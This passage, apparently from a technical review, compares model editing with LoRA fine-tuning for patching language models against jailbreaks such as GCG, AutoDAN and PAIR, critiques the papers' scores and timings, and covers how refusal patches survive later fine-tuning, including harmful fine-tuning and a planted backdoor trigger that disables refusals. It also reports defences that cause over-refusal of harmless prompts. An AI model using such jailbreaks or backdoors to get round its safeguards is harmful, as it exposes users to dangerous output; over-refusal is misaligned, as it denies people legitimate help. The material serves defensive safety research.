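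LoRA also performed better on Llama 2 than its average ASR of 8.6% suggests (editing's was 0.1%). After LoRA, AutoDAN succeeded 0.5% of the time and PAIR 1%. Nearly all the remaining successes came from GCG, whose results varied widely between benchmarks. Its ASR was 2% on AdvBench but 50% on JailbreakBench, slightly higher than the unpatched model's 46%.

### Problems with the ability scores

The papers also report results on seven standard language tasks, and some of them look wrong. After LoRA, Vicuna's scores on all seven are within 1.1 percentage points of unpatched Llama 2's, and Llama 2's are within 1.3 points of unpatched Vicuna's. Yet each model is 10 or 11 points away from its own unpatched score on one of the tasks. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the two rows. If the MT-Bench scores were swapped too, LoRA would score 6.90 on Vicuna and 5.64 on Llama 2. LoRA would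 still beat editing on three models, but one of them would be Vicuna instead of Llama 2.

The reasoning scores are even harder to believe. Unpatched Vicuna scores 98.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The hardened Llama-3-8B in Wang, Qin and colleagues' experiment scored 75.4%, and Vicuna is an older, weaker model, so it almost certainly did not solve 98% of the problems. Perhaps the scoring checked something easier than the final answer, but the researchers don't explain the score. The test also fails to detect damage. After being patched with LED, Vicuna lost three of its 6.77 points on MT-Bench but still scored 97.4% for reasoning.

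That leaves MT-Bench as the main evidence on ability. It has only 80 questions and a language model marks the answers, so Vicuna's gain of 0.07 after editing is too small to show an improvement, but the losses of two or three points are probably real.

### How fair the contest was

The LoRA patch was trained on very little data. Wang, Weng and colleagues used the same 200 HarmBench requests as for the edit, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4. They went through the data once and updated the weights after every eight examples, for 25 updates in total. Wang, Qin and colleagues used at least 940 updates and 20,000 harmless conversations to patch a model of similar size.

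The learning rate was also high, at 0.001 for Vicuna and 0.002 for Llama 2, or 10 to 20 times the rate that Wang, Qin and colleagues used for LoRA. LoRA multiplies BA by a scaling factor, which was only 0.25 here, so these rates are less extreme than they sound. Still, taking a few large steps on a small data set is a poor way to fine-tune, and the erratic GCG results are what one might expect.

Both methods used the same 200 requests, but the edit had more data. It also used a neutral question about each harmful word, and information about ordinary text from the matrix C. In the standard procedure, C summarises about 44 million tokens (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*). LoRA had no harmless examples, divergence penalty or replay, so nothing in its training discouraged the model from refusing everything.

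The refusals differed too. The edit sends every harmful request to one fixed sentence, while LoRA had to learn 200 different refusals. This put LoRA at a disadvantage, since the edit was also much weaker in *EVA*'s tests when it had to produce specific refusals. Wang, Weng and colleagues varied LoRA's refusals because they expected a model trained on a single sentence to repeat it in answer to everything. That is a real risk when the training data contains only refusals, but the usual remedy is to add harmless prompts with normal answers, which would have let both methods use the same sentence.

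LED was at a different disadvantage because its inventors had not released their code, so Wang, Weng and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper. LED lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score by 0.84 points in *EVA*, compared with 0.18 in Zhao and colleagues' own test. The models and settings may not match exactly, but the gap is wide enough that the rebuilt version may do more harm than the original. The circuit breakers ran with default settings, which may not suit Vicuna.

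The fresh attacks in *EVA* targeted only the edited models. They raised the ASR on the edited Vicuna to 11.2%, higher than the table's figures for circuit breakers and LED. But those two were tested only on old prompts, so their ASR against new ones is unknown.

### What the clock measured

The reported times are no more reliable than the ability scores. LoRA took 1.5 hours for 200 examples, or 27 seconds per example. In the same table of timings, Wang, Qiu and colleagues report that VLGuard, a fine-tuning method for models that read images, took 2.0 hours for 2,977 examples on an eight-billion-parameter model. That is 2.4 seconds per example, or less if it went through the data more than once. At VLGuard's rate, LoRA would need about eight minutes for 200 examples, a third of the time editing took. LED's 6.2 hours are even stranger, because LED also made only 25 updates. The times may include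 loading, testing or a search for settings, or may come from longer runs than the papers describe.

VLGuard is also a better comparison for editing than the LoRA baseline, because it had a proper training set. On InternVL3.5-8B, VLGuard reduced the average ASR to 1.8%. Editing reduced it to 0.9% and took 0.8 hours. Editing also preserved slightly more ability on that model, scoring 69.3 on MM-Vet-v2 compared with 67.5 for VLGuard. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLGuard lost ten points on MM-Vet-v2 and editing lost 1.4, but VLGuard did better on the other two tests of image understanding. Fine-tuning with enough data therefore came close to editing at blocking attacks, although it used about 15 times as many examples.

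The editing time almost certainly leaves out the calculation of C, which both papers describe as cached in advance. Gupta, Lu and colleagues found that this calculation takes about eight hours per layer for Llama-2-7B on one A6000 processor. DELMAN edits two layers, so calculating C for both would take about 16 hours, forty times as long as the edit. The calculation is faster on newer processors and with a program that stops at the layer being edited. Timings for Llama-3-8B in *LOKI* (2026), a paper on editing facts, imply about one hour on an H200 for two layers at the same depth.

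Leaving out the time to compute C can change which method looks faster. In the LOKI paper's timings, MEMIT was faster without it than LOKI, which took 17.6 seconds per edit and doesn't need C. Including the time to compute C for five layers, spread over 600 edits, made MEMIT 1.38 times slower than LOKI.

A developer may be able to avoid most of this preparation. Gupta, Lu and colleagues recommend a sample of ten tokens for each dimension of the key, which for Llama 2 means about 110,000 tokens, or 0.25% of the usual number. Edits to facts worked about as well with this sample, and the preparation took minutes. However, they tested only single edits and single batches, and they did not measure general ability after the edits. C is meant to protect that ability over a long series of edits, so the smaller sample is still unproven for repeated patching.

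The papers don't specify whether the times include calls to GPT-4. Editing uses GPT-4 to pick out harmful words and write passages about them, and LoRA uses it to write refusals, so excluding these calls wouldn't give either method much of an advantage.

### What fifty patches would cost

At the reported rates, fifty patches take 20 GPU-hours by editing and 75 by LoRA. Editing therefore saves 55 GPU-hours, or $55 if an hour on an A40 costs a dollar. Calculating C in full would use 16 of those hours, but the developer has to do it only once for each released model.

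Testing takes more resources than patching. If the developer retests all the jailbreaks patched so far each time it adds a patch, fifty patches require 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 test runs.

Suppose each run takes 0.1 GPU-hours, enough to generate and judge 100 answers at 3.6 seconds each. The totals are then:

| GPU-hours for fifty patches | Editing | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Making the patches | 20 | 75 |
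| Retesting the jailbreaks | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Total | 147.5 | 202.5 |

Editing uses 73% fewer GPU-hours than LoRA if the developer counts only the patches, but only 27% fewer if the tests are included. Total testing time grows with the square of the number of patches, and from the 22nd patch onwards it exceeds the total time that editing has saved. Running new attacks after each patch would widen the gap between the two percentages, since even 10 GPU-hours per patch would add 500 GPU-hours to both columns.

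Staff time probably matters more than any of this. Sangfor spends two hours of staff time on each new threat to its guard. At that rate, fifty patches would take 100 hours with either method. Saving 1.1 hours of training would shorten one of Sangfor's 16-to-24-hour rounds by only 5–7%. Both methods also produce new weights, which the developer has to load onto every server, test on a small share of traffic and be ready to withdraw. The size of the update makes little difference, because an edit with 200 keys changes each matrix by an amount of rank 200 at most, so the developer can send it as two thin matrices, as with LoRA.

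These totals assume that each patch starts from the previous version, which is also the approach most likely to cause forgetting and collapse. If the developer instead starts from the released model each time and applies all the patches so far, the totals change a lot. The fiftieth LoRA update has to train on the examples from all fifty patches, whereas editing can reuse the keys and target values from earlier patches.

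In a comparable edit of 10,000 facts in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues took 6.5 hours to find the target values and then only 0.9 hours to change the weights. Fifty patches with 200 keys each also make 10,000 keys. Even if each update took 0.9 hours on top of the 0.4 hours for its own patch, the series would take 65 hours.

| GPU-hours to make fifty patches | Editing | LoRA, reported rate | LoRA, VLGuard's rate |
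|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch added to the previous version | 20 | 75 | 7 |
| All patches redone from the released model | 65 at most | 1,913 | 171 |

The estimates are rough, since they combine different models and processors, and proper fine-tuning would also need harmless examples. If LoRA really runs at VLGuard's rate, it takes less compute than editing for a simple chain. But editing takes less compute at both rates when the developer starts afresh each time, which seems a better argument for editing than the 0.4 hours in the table. It is still unknown whether a model can absorb 10,000 refusal keys in one edit and remain useful.

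### Partial substitutes for the missing experiment

Some studies from 2026 compare side effects that *DELMAN* and *EVA* did not measure, though for defences outside the model's weights. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guard that learns by storing past interactions in a memory. The paper compares it with guards fine-tuned with LoRA on interactions from five kinds of attack and then tested on a sixth. The memory guard scored higher on three of the six attacks, by an average of 7.2 F1 points, and lower on the other three, by an average of 3.0. However, it could keep learning during the test, and the fine-tuned guards could not.

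The fine-tuned guards also blocked many harmless prompts. Those based on Qwen3-8B refused 52.5% of XSTest's safe prompts and 94.1% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Fine-tuning another guard, LlamaGuard-3, raised its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard from 18.7% to 85.1%. A guard only has to decide whether to block, so a main model might behave differently. But the LoRA baseline in *DELMAN* was trained only on refusals, and nobody checked whether it or the edited models refused harmless prompts too often.

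Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured ability, over-refusal and running cost together for 11 defences on six open models. A filter that rejects improbable text preserved performance on hard exam questions well but refused many ordinary requests from real users, so a system can keep a good exam score while becoming worse to use. Self-Defend, which first checks the intention behind a request, cut the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that Mistral answered from 28% to 1%, but on Gemma it fully refused more than half of the safe prompts.

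The same study shows why results on one model are not enough to choose a method. PriorityGoal, an instruction to the model to put safety first, was the most effective of the 11 defences on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, cutting the share of unsafe prompts answered from 18% to 7.5%. But on Llama-3.1, it raised the share from 7.5% to 26%. *EVA*'s timings for text models cover only Vicuna.

None of these studies compares editing with fine-tuning over a long series of patches. A fair experiment would give both methods the same jailbreak reports, harmless examples and refusal text, and would use a carefully tuned fine-tuning recipe. It would apply perhaps fifty patches in order, once building each patch on the previously patched model and once starting from the released model each time. After every patch, the researchers would rerun the earlier jailbreaks, test for over-refusal on prompts such as those in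 OR-Bench-Hard, and launch new attacks with an equal budget against each version.

This is feasible on a small model. Two methods with two procedures each make four series, and retesting their jailbreaks would take 510 GPU-hours at the rate assumed above, compared with 680 for the experiments in *DELMAN*. Running new attacks would take more GPU-hours, but a researcher could limit this by running them only after every tenth patch.

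### Larger models and other designs

*DELMAN* and *EVA* cover only small text models of the standard transformer design. A developer has to make either kind of patch separately for each model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, lists this as a drawback of fine-tuning because each model needs its own computing time, expertise and good data. Editing has the same drawback, since C, the keys and the target values are specific to one model's weights.

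Editing also takes more computation as layers grow. The keys in Llama-2-70B have 28,672 dimensions, compared with 11,008 in the 7B version. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so each inversion in the editing formula would take about 18 times as much. That is still small compared with fine-tuning a model of that size, and calculating C is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Larger models may also separate harmful and harmless uses of a word more cleanly by the time the text reaches the edited layer, which would help, but neither paper tested this.

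Model editing is harder in mixture-of-experts models. These replace a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, each with its own W₂, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A harmful word may go to different experts in different sentences, so the developer would need to edit every expert that might receive it and calculate a separate C for each. A jailbreak that changed the routing could send the word to an expert without the patch. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem more easily by training the attention matrices, which every token uses.

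Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. A harmful word may appear many times in that text, which gives an edit more chances to trigger a refusal, but also more chances to interrupt the model on a harmless question, such as whether a medicine is safe. MT-Bench and short exam questions would miss many of these interruptions.

Tests also take more compute when answers are longer. If a reasoning model writes ten times as much text per answer, retesting the jailbreaks over fifty patches takes 1,275 GPU-hours instead of 127.5. If the patches take as many GPU-hours as before, the 55 hours saved by editing would be about 4% of the total.

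## Carrying patches into the next model version

Developers make each weight patch for one set of weights, which rarely stays the same for long. The developer may fine-tune the patched model to improve its coding, or let a customer fine-tune it on company documents, and either can weaken the patch by accident. Eventually the developer replaces the base model, and the new one doesn't have the patch.

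### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how well edits survive later training. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in a model, fine-tuned it on something else, usually common-sense reasoning questions, and then tested the facts again. The study covers 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning, and the edits usually became less reliable. These are some of the scores on zsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer itself:

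| Model and number of edits | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 | MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

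AlphaEdit, which confines each edit to directions that are rarely active on ordinary text, usually lost more edits to fine-tuning than MEMIT did. But with 1,000 edits to Llama 2, so many of MEMIT's edits had failed from the start that AlphaEdit still had slightly more working edits after fine-tuning. The effect of the type of fine-tuning varied by model. Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits in Llama 2, but in GPT-J it removed fewer than LoRA did.

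The researchers also report an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Their headline figure is 25.3%, for GPT-J after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA training. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same model's score fell by 40 points. The score probably includes credit for partly correct answers, which might explain some of the gap. But another entry reports a flip ratio of zero where the score fell by 66 points, which looks like a mistake, so it is safer to rely on the scores.

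Cheng and colleagues then tried to protect the edits by fine-tuning only the layers they had not edited. They report that this damaged more edits than fine-tuning every layer, but their figures for Llama 2 don't agree with each other. In the comparison of layers, the scores after fine-tuning every layer are identical, to two decimal places, to GPT2-XL's scores in the main results. The main results give much lower scores for Llama 2. These are AlphaEdit's results on CounterFact, rounded to one decimal place:

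| Layers fine-tuned in Llama 2 | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, according to the comparison of layers | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All, according to the main results | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

If the main results are right, fine-tuning every layer damaged the edits most, and the surprising finding does not hold. Either way, excluding the edited layers from fine-tuning did not protect the edits.

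The editing formula suggests why. An edit targets a particular key, which earlier layers compute. In the worked example, the first edit changed W from [1, 0] to [1, 0.5], which adds 0.5 to the output for the key (0, 1). If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the same prompt now produces the key (0.2, 0.6), the edit adds only 0.3, even though W is unchanged. Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to the edited output.

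AlphaEdit's extra losses are harder to explain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite rarely used directions because doing so barely affects the training loss. However, plain gradient descent changes W₂ only along the keys that the training data produces, so it should barely change those directions. LoRA might change them more, because its matrix A starts with random numbers, so BA can respond to directions the data never uses. This explanation fits the results for GPT-J but not for Llama 2.

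*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that later training erases edited facts more easily than a model's original knowledge, which stayed relatively stable through the four kinds of training tested.

All of these edits changed facts, and refusals could survive better or worse. Cheng and colleagues noticed that edits tended to survive if the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and to vanish if it was a rare one. A stock refusal consists of common words the model already produces often, which might help it last. But fine-tuning weakens refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise conversations, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 30.9%.

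### Restoring refusals with one example

Zhang and colleagues repaired this damage by fine-tuning on a single example, which paired a general question about getting round security checks with a refusal. They chose it from 256 candidates by looking for the one that would make the model behave most like the original on harmful requests while still behaving like the fine-tuned model on its new task. They trained on it ten times.

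The "attack" in these tests is the fine-tuning itself, so the ASR covers plain harmful requests:

| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked on Llama after the researchers planted a hidden trigger that switched off its refusals. It cut the attack success rate with the trigger from 92.7% to zero. On Llama-2-7B, the repair took 0.02 GPU-hours, just over a minute. The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1, but they used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least that many.

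The proposed explanation is that refusal training pushes the weights in only a few directions, so one example can replace many. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest directions accounted for 92% of the gradient's squared magnitude. A high share is partly expected, because the gradient for a matrix cannot have more independent directions than the training text has tokens, and a single refusal is short. The better evidence is that the gradient from one example shared most of its main directions with the average gradient over the whole set.

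A general refusal worked better than one about a specific harm. On Llama-2-7B, the best general examples cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95.2% to zero, while a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%. When the researchers used a formula to add the main refusal directions to the weights, increasing the strength beyond 1.2 times the standard amount made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

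### A patch trained for weights that will change

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prepare the repair before any customer arrives. TRACE trains a LoRA patch φ while deliberately damaging a copy of the model, alternating between two steps:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers and ordinary tasks)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals and ordinary tasks)

The first step makes the model θ a little more willing to answer harmful requests. The second freezes θ and trains the patch φ to restore the refusals. The patch therefore has to work on a series of increasingly damaged models. After a customer finishes fine-tuning, the provider adds φ to the customer's weights without further training.

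The researchers compared TRACE with the one-example repair on models that had trained on three sets of harmful examples. The safety rate is the share of harmful requests that get a safe answer, according to a classifier:

| Harmful training examples | Model | No repair | One example | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 36% | 100% |
| 500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 67% | 100% |
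| 500 | Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 53% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 13% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Qwen3.5-9B | 2% | 2% | 100% |

These figures contradict Zhang and colleagues, who report full recovery even after 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful data, which may explain some of the difference, but one example may not always be enough.

TRACE kept accuracy on the customers' own tasks within 1.7 percentage points of the unrepaired models, and Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell by only 0.3 points. Training the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to each model took 0.41 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the one-example repair. A provider could therefore add the patch to 500 customer models in about three and a half minutes instead of two hours.

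### Ordinary refusals and specific patches

The main tests in both studies use plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak. A model can refuse all of these and still fail against a jailbreak, as the released model did before its patches. So neither study shows that restoring ordinary refusals also restores a patch against a jailbreak such as a particular kind of role-play. It might help a little, since ordinary refusals and the patch both depend on the model's tendency to refuse, but the developer has to rerun the regression suite on the repaired model to find out.

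One of TRACE's experiments gives some reason for doubt. When Li and colleagues trained φ only on the undamaged model, it achieved a safety rate of 16% on a customer's model, compared with 100% for the full method. A quick jailbreak patch is also trained on just one version of the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the undamaged model already refused plain requests, so φ had little to learn, whereas a model that needs a jailbreak patch still answers the jailbreak.

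A developer could adapt TRACE by adding the jailbreak prompts from all earlier patches to its refusal data. This would train the patch to block them on a model whose weights keep changing. The approach seems worth trying, but the developer would also need to test for over-refusal, which Li and colleagues left to future work along with adaptive attacks.

### Keeping versions that can be undone

Some patches will have to be removed later, so the developer should keep the released checkpoint unchanged. For every patch, it should store the change to the weights, the version it started from, the harmful and harmless examples, and the tests with their judge and results. The stored change allows a quick rollback. The examples and tests matter more in the long run because only they carry over to a new base model.

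Withdrawing the latest patch is simple. If version n has the weights Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + Δₙ, subtracting Δₙ restores the previous version, apart from rounding errors. These errors can matter because many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is precise to only two or three digits. In this format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, because the next larger number it can store is about 1.008. Subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996. Reloading a saved copy of the previous version is therefore safer than subtracting.

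Subtracting an older patch works just as well if the developer calculated each patch separately, starting from the released weights. If the developer calculated later patches on top of the older one, subtracting the older patch does not produce the model the developer would have had without it.

The two conflicting edits from the earlier example show the difference. The first has key (0, 1) and target 1, and the second has key (1, 1) and target 0.

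| Version | Weights | Output for the first key | Output for the second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | [1, 0] | 0 | 1 |
| Both edits in sequence | [0.993, −0.246] | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both edits, then the first subtracted | [0.993, −0.746] | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second edit calculated from the released model | [0.995, −0.498] | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The second edit had to counteract the first, so it made a larger change than it would have alone. With the first edit gone, that extra change remains and the second edit's effect is too strong. For a refusal patch, this could make the model over-refuse more. The same can happen with LoRA adapters if the developer trained the second while the first was switched on.

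Customer fine-tuning creates a similar problem. Suppose the first edit raised the second weight from 0 in the released model to 0.5, and a customer's training then lowered it to 0.2. Subtracting the edit would leave −0.3 instead of 0. TRACE avoids this when the provider adds φ after the customer's training and keeps a copy of the weights without it. Dropping φ then restores the customer's model exactly.

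At a major release, the developer should first run the whole regression suite on the new base model, since some old jailbreaks may no longer work. It can leave those out of the training data to reduce the risk of over-refusal, but should keep them in the tests in case a later patch makes them work again. It then retrains on the pooled data for the jailbreaks that still work. The new model should write its own normal answers to the harmless examples, because training on the old answers will pull it towards the old model's style and mistakes.

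### When to stop patching and retrain

A developer that keeps adding quick patches needs to know when to stop and retrain from the released model. The safe number of patches varies widely by model and editing method, so a fixed limit is a poor guide. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), ROME and MEMIT reduced a three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on mathematics and trivia questions to about zero after 50 sequential edits. With AlphaEdit, accuracy on the mathematics test was still 62% after 100 edits. GPT-J, by contrast, had withstood about 1,400 MEMIT edits.

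It is better for the developer to set limits on the damage itself, measured as forgetting, over-refusal and divergence from the released model. General ability tests alone may detect the damage too late. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, GPT-J kept its performance on other language tasks even as MEMIT's edits disrupted more and more neighbouring facts.

Here is an example in which all the limits and results are invented. The developer will retrain if average forgetting exceeds 5 percentage points, if over-refusal rises more than 3 points above the released model's 5%, or if the average divergence D on ordinary text exceeds 0.05. It tests over-refusal on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful and checks all three measures after every fifth patch:

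| After patch | Average forgetting | Rise in over-refusal | Divergence D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 0.014 |
| 15 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.027 |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 4.1 points | 0.046 |

Over-refusal exceeds its limit by patch 20, so the developer retrains, even though forgetting and divergence are still within their limits. The over-refusal limit applies to the total rise since release because no single interval added more than 1.5 points.

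If the patched model refuses 50 prompts that the released model answered, and answers 9 that the released model refused, the approximate 95% interval for the rise in the refusal rate is 2.6 to 5.6 points, so the true rise could still be below the limit. Waiting for certainty would mean adding more patches to a model that probably already refuses too much.

Between patches 15 and 20, over-refusal rose by 0.3 points per patch. At that rate it passed the limit at about patch 17, so checking after every patch would have caught it sooner. If the developer adds three more quick patches while retraining the new version, the rise will reach about 5 points. The limit should therefore be lower than the most over-refusal the developer will accept.

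If over-refusal had instead stayed near 1 point until patch 18 and then jumped to 4, patch 18 would be the likely cause. The developer could return to version 17 and make a narrower patch for that jailbreak, without retraining on everything.
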